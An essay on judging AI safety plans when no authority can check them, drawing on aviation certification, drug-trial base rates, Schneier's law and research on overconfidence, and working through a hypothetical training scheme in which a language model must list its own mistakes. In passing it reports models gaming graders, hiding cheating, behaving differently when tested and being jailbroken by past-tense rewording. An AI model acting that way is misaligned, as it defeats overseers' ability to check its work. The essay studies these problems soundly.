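# How to judge a new technical safety plan when no authority can check it

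## What it means to have no authority that can check a plan

A technical safety plan is a proposed method for making a dangerous technology safe, together with the claim that it will prevent a stated harm. For example, an engineer might propose a pressure valve for a steam boiler and claim that it will keep the boiler from bursting. A plan is sound if the method would in fact prevent the harm under the conditions named in the plan; otherwise it is unsound, however good the argument for it.

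To judge whether a plan is sound, people usually rely on an authority, which can be a body, a standard or a track record that they have good reason to trust. An airline buying a new aircraft does not recalculate the failure rates of its flight controls, because a regulator has already examined them. New technologies often have no such authority. There is none now for plans to make advanced AI systems safe, but people still have to decide which of those plans to fund, build or rely on.

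Without an authority, whoever judges a plan has to rely on checks. A check is any procedure whose result should differ between sound and unsound plans. For example, trying to pick a lock is a check on the lock, but looking at its finish is not, because good and bad locks can look equally fine.

### Body, standard and record

Civil aviation has a recognised expert body, an agreed standard and a record of results. Another field can lack any one of these and still have the others.

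In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner. It judges the design against a set of rules. One rule covers catastrophic failures of aircraft systems, which normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", and no single fault may be enough to cause it. In the FAA's guidance on meeting this rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), "extremely improbable" corresponds to a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

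That number comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a ceiling of one per ten million flight hours for all accidents caused by aircraft systems. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the ceiling equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA has kept this figure because aircraft designed to meet it and to follow fail-safe design rules have stayed acceptably safe in service. The calculation alone is not enough for the FAA, and an applicant who calculates one in a billion still does not meet the requirement if experience indicates that the failure can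 happen.

So the standard relies on aviation's long, public accident record. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights during 2025, or 1.32 per million. This count shows how well design rules, maintenance and training work together, but it doesn't directly test the one-in-a-billion figure because it includes accidents of every kind.

Drug development records are useful in another way, because they cover failures as thoroughly as successes. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) draws on 406,038 entries of trial data for more than 21,000 compounds. An industry analysis of trials between 2006 and 2015, summarised in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, estimated that a drug entering human trials had a 9.6 per cent chance of eventually winning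 approval. Someone who knows nothing about a new drug's chemistry can still infer from this rate that it will probably fail.

Losing one of these supports weakens the others. A body with no standard and no record can offer only its members' opinions, and a standard with no record may measure the wrong thing for years before anyone notices.

AI safety has many experts, but they have little to appeal to when they judge a plan. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes a field with limited standardisation and no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision about how much risk to accept. There is little evidence on whether risk-management practices work in the real world, partly because of a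 lack of incident reporting. According to the report, computer scientists also cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. The aviation rule requires roughly that kind of assurance for a flight-control system.

Companies have partly filled the gap with their own rules. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models, though Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in its *Second key update* that outsiders find these commitments difficult to verify. A few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law. A law that requires a company to publish its plan helps people judge the plan, but it doesn't ensure that the plan is sound.

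### Why safety plans are hard to judge even among new ideas

Most new ideas acquire a track record quickly. The inventor of a longer-lasting battery, for example, can run it until it stops. A safety plan is harder to judge because it claims that something will not happen. If the disaster is rare, a year without one is the likely result whether the plan is sound or useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated that if software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they run one copy, and about 114 years if they run 10,000.

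Failure can also do too much harm to serve as a lesson. When a drug fails in the middle of its trials, the developer loses money and the failure is added to the record. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar contrast within AI in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). If a research error spoils an attempt to train a more capable model, the team can try again. If the error is in a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use), there may be no second attempt, or only one after heavy losses. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma," in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

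People test safety plans in mild conditions because severe ones are dangerous, but a plan that succeeds in mild conditions may not succeed in severe ones. Carlsmith discusses an extreme case, a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human. People would most like to test whether it would leave humans in control when it had a real opportunity to take over, but nobody can run that test safely. He does not conclude that experiments are useless. Before he hands an acquaintance called Bob a butcher's knife, he can be quite confident, from what he knows of Bob, that Bob will not stab him with it. People disagree about whether the new situation differs from the old ones in a way that matters. With AI it might, because a capable enough system could behave well during tests because they are tests, and Carlsmith accepts that this is a crucial problem.

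Weaker versions of this gap have already appeared. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. They also describe a study of language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the more reliable versions on standard benchmarks. In other work, researchers got past a model's safety training just by rewriting a harmful request in the past tense.

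### An example: the admission penalty

A hypothetical plan shows these difficulties together. Developers train a language model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Under the plan, the model must also list any mistakes after each answer, and it loses points for every mistake it leaves off the list. The plan's author claims that a model trained with this admission penalty will admit its own mistakes, including those its users cannot detect. The aim is to keep people from acting on wrong answers, in medicine or engineering for instance, when they cannot tell that the answers are wrong.

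The admission penalty is hypothetical, but a similar method is in use. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to produce a "confession", a second output that trainers judge on honesty alone. The hypothetical plan punishes silence, whereas OpenAI's method raises the reward if the model admits to cheating on a test or ignoring an instruction, and lets it keep whatever reward the cheating earned.

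Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect confession training to work. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming task correctly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Training that rewards the grader's approval will then favour the fake. The confession is graded separately, with its own odds. Even if a false confession fools its grader half the time, an honest one gets more reward on average as long as the grader can verify it more than half the time. A model that cheated can usually help the grader do this by pointing to exactly how it cheated.

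One test of the idea used a grader known to be bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of these failures in the answers, while the accuracy of the confessions, which the same grader marked, rose to nearly 100 per cent.

This is encouraging for the admission penalty, but less so than it first appears. In the team's published example, the model had noted in its reasoning that its word counts might not be exact, so it already had a doubt to report. Barak and colleagues found that honest confessions were less likely when the model had failed through confusion than when it had misbehaved on purpose. Confusion is the more worrying case for the invented plan, because the model may well miss a mistake that every user misses. The team adds that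 a model might answer a confession's questions honestly but leave out anything nobody thought to ask about. The results also come from OpenAI testing its own method.

### What measurement, science and argument can each settle

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, and his division helps to locate the part of a plan that is in doubt.

Carlsmith calls work "number-go-up" when it can be judged by a clear quantitative measure, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. "Normal science" involves fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted, whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts, and whether the mathematics is right. Carlsmith thinks people answer these questions fairly well because they can repeatedly test ideas by experiment and use formal methods such as proof. In "conceptual" research, they can do neither. They think, argue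 and form a view, but get no later result that shows whether they were right. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he considers the human record much weaker because disagreements persist for so long.

The label depends on what evidence is available when someone needs to judge the work, not on how much thought the work took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside Carlsmith's conceptual category because physicists could test its predictions. Work can change category, as some theoretical ideas about deceptive AI systems did once models became capable enough for experiments. Carlsmith calls this picture highly simplified, and most real plans fall under more than one heading.

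The admission penalty falls under all of them. Its author can give the model questions with known answers, measure what share of its mistakes it admits, and see whether that number goes up. Explaining why it went up is a matter for normal science. The model may have become better at reporting errors in general, or it may have learned which sorts of error the trainers tend to look for. Experiments on new topics and other models could help to tell these apart. The difference matters in practice. In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, one of Carlsmith's examples of experimental work, training a model against the bad intentions visible in its written reasoning hid the cheating without removing it.

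The last step of the plan is the claim about mistakes that users cannot detect, which experiments cannot confirm directly. That would take a list of mistakes that nobody can detect, and anyone who had such a list would have detected them. Researchers can get closer by choosing questions to which they know the answer and the users do not, or by training on easy problems and seeing whether the habit persists on harder ones that they can still mark. Good results would count in the plan's favour. But every mistake in those experiments is one that somebody could find, so applying the results to mistakes that nobody can find requires an argument that the two kinds are alike. Carlsmith makes the same point about safety cases in general, arguing that however good the experiments are, combining them into an accurate estimate of risk is partly conceptual work.

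Years of use will not show whether the admission penalty works either, although they eventually show whether an aircraft is safe. When a safety analysis overlooks a fault in an airliner, the fault may cause a crash, and investigators then look for the cause and add it to the record. But a mistake that the model does not admit and no user notices is never recorded, so after five years of use the penalty could look flawless whether or not it worked.

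### Base rates and likelihood ratios

If nobody can confirm that a plan is sound, whoever judges it has only evidence that makes its soundness more or less probable. Two quantities describe how far a piece of evidence should change an opinion, and both can be explained using the example of a drawer of old batteries.

Suppose the drawer holds 100 batteries, of which 20 still have charge. The base rate of charged batteries is 20 per cent, and that is the sensible estimate of the chance that a battery picked at random is charged, before any test. Now suppose a cheap tester lights up for 18 of the 20 charged batteries (90 per cent) and 24 of the 80 flat ones (30 per cent). The likelihood ratio of a light is 90 divided by 30, or 3, so a charged battery is three times as likely to light the tester as a flat one.

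Of the 42 batteries that light the tester, 18 have charge, so a battery that passes has a 43 per cent chance of being good and is still more likely to be flat. Multiplying odds gives the same answer. The odds before the test were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives 3 to 4, which is a 43 per cent chance. If only 2 in 100 batteries in the drawer were charged, a battery that passed would have about a 6 per cent chance of being good. The tester is more informative when it stays dark, since only 2 of the 58 batteries that fail to light it have any charge.

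A likelihood ratio is how many times as often a result occurs with sound safety plans as with unsound ones. If a result is equally common with both, the ratio is 1, and the procedure that produced it was not a check. The base rate is the share of past cases that turned out well within a chosen set, called the reference class, and it depends on which set one picks. For example, *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* reports that 9.6 per cent of all drug candidates could expect approval, but only 6.2 per cent of psychiatric ones.

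Nobody has counted the unpublished failures among plans like the admission penalty or knows the likelihood ratios to two figures, but rough values still help. Suppose the author reports that the model now admits far more of its mistakes on questions with known answers. A sound plan would almost certainly produce that result, but so would a plan that had merely taught the model which errors its trainers look for. If unsound plans of that sort are common, the likelihood ratio is not far above 1.

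## Why the author's own confidence is weak evidence

A safety plan's author is often certain that it will work. This certainty is weak evidence, even though the author has usually thought about the plan for longer than anyone else. Cryptographers learned long ago to give such certainty very little weight, and psychologists have since found several ways people misjudge their own ideas.

### Schneier's law

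A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. In 1864 the mathematician Charles Babbage remarked that everyone with even a moderate knowledge of codebreaking was convinced they could construct a cipher nobody else could solve. David Kahn made much the same complaint a century later in *The Codebreakers*, his history of the subject. The security researcher Bruce Schneier quotes both men in *Schneier's Law* and adds his own version, that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that they themselves can't break.

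Schneier is more concerned with a faulty inference than with the faith in their own talent that Babbage and Kahn saw in people. Someone builds a cipher, tries to break it, fails, and treats the failure as evidence that nobody can break it. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, recalled in its documentation that he had done this as a student in the early 1970s. He was sure that even government agencies could not crack his scheme. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, as a simple homework exercise in codebreaking.

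An author's confidence is weak evidence that a plan is sound because authors look for flaws in a draft, repair the ones they find, and repeat until they find none. Suppose Ana's draft has ten flaws, of which she can see seven, and Ben's has seven, all of which he can see. After the repairs, Ana's plan still has three flaws and Ben's has none, yet both authors have searched hard and ended up finding nothing. If every author continues until that happens, it happens equally often with sound and unsound plans. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the final search doesn't help distinguish sound plans from unsound ones.

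A skilled author sees more flaws and so ends up with a sound plan more often. That is a reason to start with a higher estimate that a skilled author's plan is sound, but the author's failure to find further flaws is no reason to raise that estimate.

Schneier links his law to the Dunning–Kruger effect. In four studies, Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested people on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how well they had done. Those in the bottom quarter scored, on average, at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice their mistakes. But Schneier's law applies even to the best cryptographer, because anyone who checks their own design for flaws uses the same knowledge they used to build it.

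This could easily happen with the admission penalty, the invented plan to make a language model list its own mistakes. Its author might notice that the model could escape the penalty by listing hundreds of imaginary mistakes, and add a penalty for false admissions. They might then notice that the model could learn to admit only mistakes in arithmetic, and add other subjects to the training. After a dozen such repairs, the author might see no other way for the model to cheat. A colleague might then point out that the model could lose fewer points by giving vaguer answers, because it is harder to call anything in them a mistake.

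Schneier thinks the only real evidence that a cipher is strong is years of analysis by the best cryptographers available. In *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (2015), he describes how two researchers easily broke a home-made component of a protocol for smart electricity grids. He also suggests asking designers what they have broken themselves. Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency, told Zimmermann he would never trust an algorithm from someone who had not first spent a long time cracking codes.

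### Certainty and understanding

*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments from 1977 in which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and had them state the probability that each answer was correct. About 20 per cent of the answers that people gave with complete certainty were wrong. The participants trusted their certainty enough to risk money on it.

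The 20 per cent figure does not carry over directly to safety plans. Overconfidence varies with the kind of question and how researchers ask for the estimate, and general-knowledge questions seem to produce a lot of it. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found that people were underconfident on quite easy questions and most overconfident on the hardest ones, and it is hard to predict whether an untried method will prevent a disaster.

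People also overrate how well they understand how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the standard experiment, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil devised in 2002. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of these they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their scores fell by roughly half a standard deviation.

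People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. A safety plan makes a claim about a mechanism, so its author may be especially prone to this error. Training may not prevent it. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works.

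Three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* cast doubt on researchers' long-held assumption that the ratings fell because writing an explanation exposed the gaps in it. After trying to explain how a zip works, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. So an author who feels less sure after writing out a plan may have found a flaw in it, or may just feel less sure of their knowledge in general.

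Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that the illusion grows when a mathematical model predicts the data well. In one of their examples, from the 1690s, Isaac Newton had to decide whether it was most likely to roll at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. He calculated correctly that six dice gave the best chance (about 67 per cent, against 62 and 60), but his verbal explanation would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Similarly, an author whose method works in a trial can be wrong about why it worked, and that mistake matters as soon as conditions change.

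### Judging one's own arguments

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people judge an argument differently when they think somebody else wrote it. In the first of two experiments, 237 people solved five short logic problems and gave a reason for each answer. They then saw the problems again, with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers replaced the participant's answer in the reminder with one they had not given, and presented the argument they had written a few minutes earlier as the other participant's.

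About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed, and the researchers left them out of the main result. Of the others, 56 per cent rejected their own argument, as did 58 per cent in the second experiment, which had 174 people.

In the second experiment, participants who had missed the swap were also fairly good at judging their own arguments. They accepted 57 per cent of their arguments for right answers and 31 per cent of those for wrong answers, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Earlier in the experiment, the same people had given a quick answer to the problem and then had a chance to change it while writing their argument. They kept 76 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. That ratio is slightly below 1, so an author's decision to stand by an answer after arguing for it was no sign that the answer was right.

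Part of this improvement may have come from the study's design. Participants whose own answer was wrong saw the correct answer beside it, which must have made the error easier to spot. A critic of a safety plan has no correct plan to compare it with. People who had solved the problem correctly were also more likely to notice the swap, so the participants who remained were weaker at the task than the full group.

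Trouche and colleagues think people are lenient with their own arguments because they agree with the conclusions, and look more closely at an argument when they disagree with its conclusion. If they are right, a colleague who badly wants the plan to work may be nearly as lenient as its author.

In *Balancing on the Creative Highwire* (2016), Justin Berg asked 339 circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do with audiences, and compared their predictions with the reactions of 13,248 audience members. People who created acts predicted the success of other people's new acts better than managers did, but had no such advantage with their own. By analogy, the most useful judge of a safety plan may be someone who has written several plans but not this one. The analogy is loose because an act succeeds if people like it, but people's approval doesn't make a safety plan work.

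### The feeling of insight

Original plans often begin with a sudden sense that everything fits. Warren (2019), in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*, describes an experiment in which Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues induced this feeling. Participants read 26 statements, half of them false, each with one word scrambled. One false statement placed the Cocos Islands, an Australian territory, in "idnionsea" (Indonesia). Participants had 20 seconds to unscramble the word, then reported whether they had an "aha" moment and rated how true the statement was.

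People rated both true and false statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, and truer still when the solution came with an aha moment. The insight concerned only the spelling of a word, but participants treated it as a sign that the whole statement was true. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, found the same effect with 3,000 people and much broader beliefs, such as the belief that people's core qualities are fixed.

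The person who proposed the admission penalty could make a similar mistake. They might feel a strong sense of insight when they realise that a single term in the scoring formula deals with both lying and silence. But this shows only that the formula is neat, which has little to do with whether a trained model will admit mistakes that nobody can see.

There is also good evidence that a feeling of insight is some guide to whether an answer is right. In *Insight Solutions Are Correct More Often Than Analytic Solutions* (2016), Carola Salvi and colleagues ran four experiments with different kinds of puzzle and asked people whether each answer had come suddenly or through step-by-step work. In all four, the sudden answers were more often right. False insights may also feel a little different from real ones. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, psychologists used related words to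 lead people towards wrong solutions to anagrams. Many of these solutions came with an aha moment, but it was weaker than with correct ones.

Those puzzles all had a single correct answer. McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026), in *The Aha! Glow*, compared such puzzles with an open-ended task by giving 100 people both. In the puzzles, participants looked for a word that goes with three others, as "cheese" goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". In the open-ended task, they invented unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After each response, they rated the strength of any insight from 0 to 10.

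On the puzzles, the strength of people's feeling of insight correlated with being right at 0.59 on average. On the open-ended task, it correlated with independent judges' creativity scores at only 0.16. When a person's feeling of insight was one point stronger than usual, the judges scored the idea only 0.08 points higher, but the person rated it 0.27 points higher on a five-point scale, about three times the increase the judges' scores justified.

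McGuinness and colleagues found a similar contrast in diaries that 53 professional writers and 45 physicists kept for two weeks. Each evening they described their most creative idea and rated it out of seven, and six months later they rated their ideas again. The writers' aha ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59, while their other ideas rose from 3.95 to 4.33. The physicists' aha ideas rose from 3.98 to 4.45. The suggested explanation is that physicists more often work on problems with one right answer. But the two groups differed in other ways, and the later ratings were still people's opinions of their own work.

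A safety plan is either sound or unsound, just as a puzzle answer is either right or wrong, but a feeling of insight may be a less reliable guide to whether the plan is sound. One theory is that insights are often correct because the feeling arises when a new idea fits what a person already knows. This helps only if what they know is accurate and relevant. People solving word puzzles already know the words, while the author of a plan for a new technology may be relying on beliefs that nobody has tested.

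### When intuition earns trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied people, such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without stopping to compare options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that a person's confidence in an intuition is not a reliable sign that it is correct. They also agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

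The evidence on overconfidence fits this account. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence, and all of them regularly find out whether they were right. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and gets this feedback hundreds of times a year.

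People who write new safety plans don't get this kind of feedback if the disaster they want to prevent is rare. The cues may also not be regular, because features that made earlier systems safe may not make a new technology safe. Long experience does not remove either problem. Someone can write plans for twenty years without ever finding out that one was wrong.

The same author may still have good intuitions about parts of the work. An engineer who trains language models every week soon learns which changes to the scoring will have an effect. If this engineer is confident that the admission penalty will make a model list more errors on test questions, that confidence is some evidence that it will. But the engineer has had no practice with mistakes that no user can detect.

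Snow's rule about codebreakers makes sense for the same reason. An attack on a cipher either recovers the message or fails, so people who attack ciphers get clear feedback and can develop good intuition for where weaknesses lie. An experienced attacker's bad feeling about a design is therefore worth investigating. Their feeling that a design has no weaknesses is less reliable, because failed attacks can't prove that there are none.

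### What certainty does to the odds

Suppose that 90 per cent of people with sound plans feel certain of them, and so do 80 per cent of people with unsound plans. Nobody has measured these shares, but the experiments make a small gap plausible. The likelihood ratio of certainty is then 90/80, or 1.125.

Suppose also that 1 per cent of plans of this kind are sound. Out of 10,000 plans, 100 are sound and 90 of their authors feel certain. The other 9,900 are unsound, and 7,920 of their authors feel certain. Of the 8,010 certain authors, 90 are right, so learning that an author is certain raises the estimated chance that the plan is sound from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

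Doubt is more informative than certainty in this example. Only 10 of the 1,990 authors who are not certain have a sound plan, so an author's doubt halves the estimated chance that the plan is sound, to 0.5 per cent. Asking authors what worries them about a plan is therefore more useful than asking how sure they are.

An author's certainty would be better evidence if authors with unsound plans felt it less often, but it would still be weak. If only 20 per cent of them felt certain, certainty would raise the estimated chance that a plan is sound from 1 per cent to a little over 4 per cent. In practice, they are likely to feel certain almost as often as authors with sound plans. Authors tend to abandon the plans they doubt, so most who present a plan have already convinced themselves that it is sound.

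### Holding out against doubters

Authors who accept that their own confidence is weak evidence still have to decide what to do when others doubt their plan. Some famous scientists were right to hold out against doubters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, has defended this kind of independence, while the effective altruism writer Gregory Lewis has argued that people should nearly always defer.

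When asked what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted general relativity, Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that this confidence may have been reasonable. Picking the right hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Most of that evidence is needed to make one hypothesis worth considering, and only a little more makes it very probable. If Einstein had enough evidence to arrive at general relativity, he probably had nearly enough to be sure of it.

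An author's confidence in a plan supports it only if evidence led the author to that plan. An author can also pick one plan among millions because it is elegant, because it resembles their earlier work, or because they would like it to be true. Einstein was confident in general relativity before the 1919 eclipse observations supported it, but the theory had already passed an outside check by explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for decades. He is also a famous example because he was right, so to judge how reliable such confidence is, one would have to count the people who were just as sure of theories that failed.

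Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) offers a more practical test based on incentives. If a share price is obviously wrong, traders can make money by correcting it, so an amateur should not expect to find many such errors. Where nobody gains by fixing a mistake, it can last for years, and an outsider may be the first to fix it. Yudkowsky describes how a standard light box failed to relieve his partner's winter depression. He could find no studies of much stronger light, so he filled their home with bright bulbs and reports that this worked.

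A small field with few rewards for safety work may well have overlooked good plans, but if few people have looked for plans of this kind, few have looked for reasons why they fail. The couple in the lighting example could also see within weeks whether the bulbs had helped, and could have taken them down if they had not. Most safety plans lack that advantage. Yudkowsky himself urges people to run experiments, make bets and admit when they lose, but that advice is hard to follow when the result may never arrive.

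Lewis makes the opposing case in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). When two equally able and well-informed people disagree, an onlooker has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis argues that each should see the disagreement as the onlooker does, because being one of the two people is not evidence of being right. He compares opinions to readings from imperfect instruments, and says a person should not prefer a reading just because it came from their own instrument. Where there are experts, he thinks people should usually adopt the experts' view, even if their own reasoning leads to a different one.

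Yudkowsky and Lewis disagree mainly about whether people can recognise when they are the exception. Yudkowsky thinks they sometimes can, by studying why the experts might have gone wrong and tracking their own successes and failures. Lewis replies that mistaken people can find equally good reasons to think themselves exceptional. The experiments on confidence support Lewis here, at least for authors with no record of tested predictions.

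Deferring to doubters is harder to justify when there is no authority. It makes sense if they are more likely to be right than the author, but they may have spent only ten minutes on the plan. General scepticism can be as uninformative as the author's certainty. If people doubt 95 per cent of unsound plans and 90 per cent of sound ones, their doubt hardly changes the odds that a plan is sound. Nor can an author take comfort from being doubted as Einstein was, since nearly everyone with a new plan is doubted. A specific objection that the author cannot answer is much stronger evidence against the plan, whoever makes it.

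Lewis also distinguishes between what seems true to a person from their own reasoning and what they should believe after taking other people's views into account. An author can use the first judgement to choose what to work on, because a field in which everyone worked only on popular ideas would miss a lot. The second is the better guide to whether anyone should depend on the plan for their safety, because relying on a doubtful plan puts other people at risk, while working on it for another year mostly takes up the author's time.

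### What authors know about how they reached the plan

Another reason to listen to authors, regardless of how sure they feel, is that they know how they arrived at the plan, while a reader sees only the finished version. They know which alternatives they tried and why they dropped them, which steps they calculated and which they guessed, and whether they settled on the conclusion before looking for reasons.

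How an author arrived at a plan can greatly affect the chance that it is sound. Suppose 1,000 possible plans would all convince a careful reader, but only one is sound. An author who kept rewriting a plan until readers liked it could have ended up with any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is the sound one is about 1 in 1,000. If another author threw out every version that failed a calculation or an experiment, and these tests left 50 of the convincing plans, including the sound one, the chance would be 1 in 50. The two finished plans might look the same to a reader, but each author could tell which process produced their own plan if they remembered accurately and were honest with themselves.

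People are often wrong about their own reasoning. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers asked people for their views on moral questions and then secretly reversed some of the answers. More than half the participants often missed the change and argued in detail for the opposite of their original answers. Similarly, an author can sincerely remember testing an idea severely when they mostly collected reasons to keep it.

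Knowing that an author is honest helps in a more limited way. It makes it unlikely that someone designed the plan to look good while hiding a known weakness. But honest authors still make mistakes, and the mistakes left in a finished plan are the ones they failed to notice.

An author's inside knowledge is most useful as evidence when they wrote it down at the time. If they kept dated notes on the versions they rejected and the test that ruled out each one, other people can check whether those tests could also have ruled out the final version. Predictions are even better evidence. If the author wrote down twenty predictions before running the admission penalty experiments, including some that other researchers thought unlikely, and eighteen came true, that is good evidence that the author understands how the model behaves in those experiments.

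## Stating the plan so that it can be shown to be wrong

Predictions written down in advance are good evidence only if the plan is specific enough that they could fail. The claim "The admission penalty makes language models more honest" is too vague, because the author can call the result progress if the trained model admits half of its mistakes, and can say the training needs more time if the model admits a tenth. Before anyone tests a plan, the author should rewrite it until some possible result would show that it is wrong.

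### How to write the plan down

1. Name the harm and the conditions under which the plan should prevent it.
2. Split the claim into steps, so that if every step is true, the harm does not happen.
3. List what each step assumes.
4. Beside each assumption, write an observation that would refute it.
5. Date the document and leave it unchanged until the tests are over.

Splitting the claim into steps matters because a good overall impression can hide a weak step. If a plan needs six steps to work, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has about a 53 per cent chance.

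The last instruction is the easiest to neglect. Suppose that 80 per cent of sound plans, and 20 per cent of unsound ones, would produce a model that admits at least nine in ten of its mistakes. An author who sets that target in advance and meets it has evidence that the plan is sound, with a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose the author sets no target and would have called five in ten a success, which 95 per cent of sound plans and 70 per cent of unsound ones would reach. If the author then reports only that the test went well, that report has a likelihood ratio of less than 1.4, even if the model admitted nine in ten.

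Authors may revise a plan after it fails a test, but the revised plan needs new tests because the authors shaped it to fit the old results.

### The admission penalty in five steps

The harm is that someone acts on a wrong answer in medicine or engineering because neither they nor the model pointed out the mistake. The conditions might be written questions in those two fields, users who aren't trying to trick the model, and a model that has finished training. The claim splits into five steps.

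| Step | What it assumes | What would refute it | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The scoring favours a complete, honest list of mistakes. | The grader finds the mistakes that the model leaves out. | A way of answering that hides a mistake and scores higher | Proof |
| 2. Training with this scoring produces a model that lists its mistakes. | The habit extends beyond the training questions. | On 1,000 new questions, the model lists fewer than 90 per cent of its mistakes. | Experiment |
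| 3. The model can tell when it is wrong. | Even a confused model has some doubt to report. | When the model sounds confident, it reports mistakes as often in right answers as in wrong ones. | Experiment |
| 4. The model also lists mistakes that users cannot detect. | These mistakes resemble the ones that graders can mark. | On questions that only specialists can mark, the share falls below 80 per cent. | Experiment where specialists can find the mistake, argument alone where nobody can |
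| 5. Users do not act on a mistake that the model has listed. | The lists are short and clear enough to read. | In a trial, more than one user in twenty follows an answer despite a correct warning. | Experiment |

The author can choose other thresholds, but has to choose them before seeing any results. Step 5 is easy to forget because it is about people rather than the model. A model that listed forty possible mistakes after every answer might easily pass step 2 while its users learned to ignore the lists.

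The last column follows Carlsmith's division of research by how people can evaluate it. Proof suits step 1 because the scoring is a formula, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find a problem with it.

Take one line of the model's answer, and let r be the probability, by the model's own estimate, that the line is a mistake. If it is a mistake and the model leaves it off the list, the grader notices with probability d and deducts p points. If the model lists it and it was not a mistake, the grader deducts q points. Assume that the grader always accepts a true admission. Leaving the line off then costs p × d × r points on average, and listing it costs q × (1 − r). Listing is the better choice when

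r > q / (q + p × d)

If the penalties are equal and the grader finds every mistake, the model scores best by listing whatever is more likely wrong than right. If the grader finds only one mistake in ten, listing a suspected mistake improves the model's expected score only when it is more than 91 per cent sure. If the grader finds none, listing never improves the score, because the model is not penalised for leaving mistakes out.

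So step 1 is false for exactly the mistakes that the plan is supposed to deal with. The scoring gives the model no reason to admit a mistake that the grader cannot find, so the plan has to rely on step 4, in which a habit of honesty carries over from mistakes that the grader can find. The author can work this out in an afternoon, before training anything.

### A claim that nobody had to take on trust

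A proof is a substitute for an authority because a reader who can follow it does not need to trust the person who wrote it. When a proof was long, most people used to have to rely on the few specialists who could follow it, but computers have largely removed that need.

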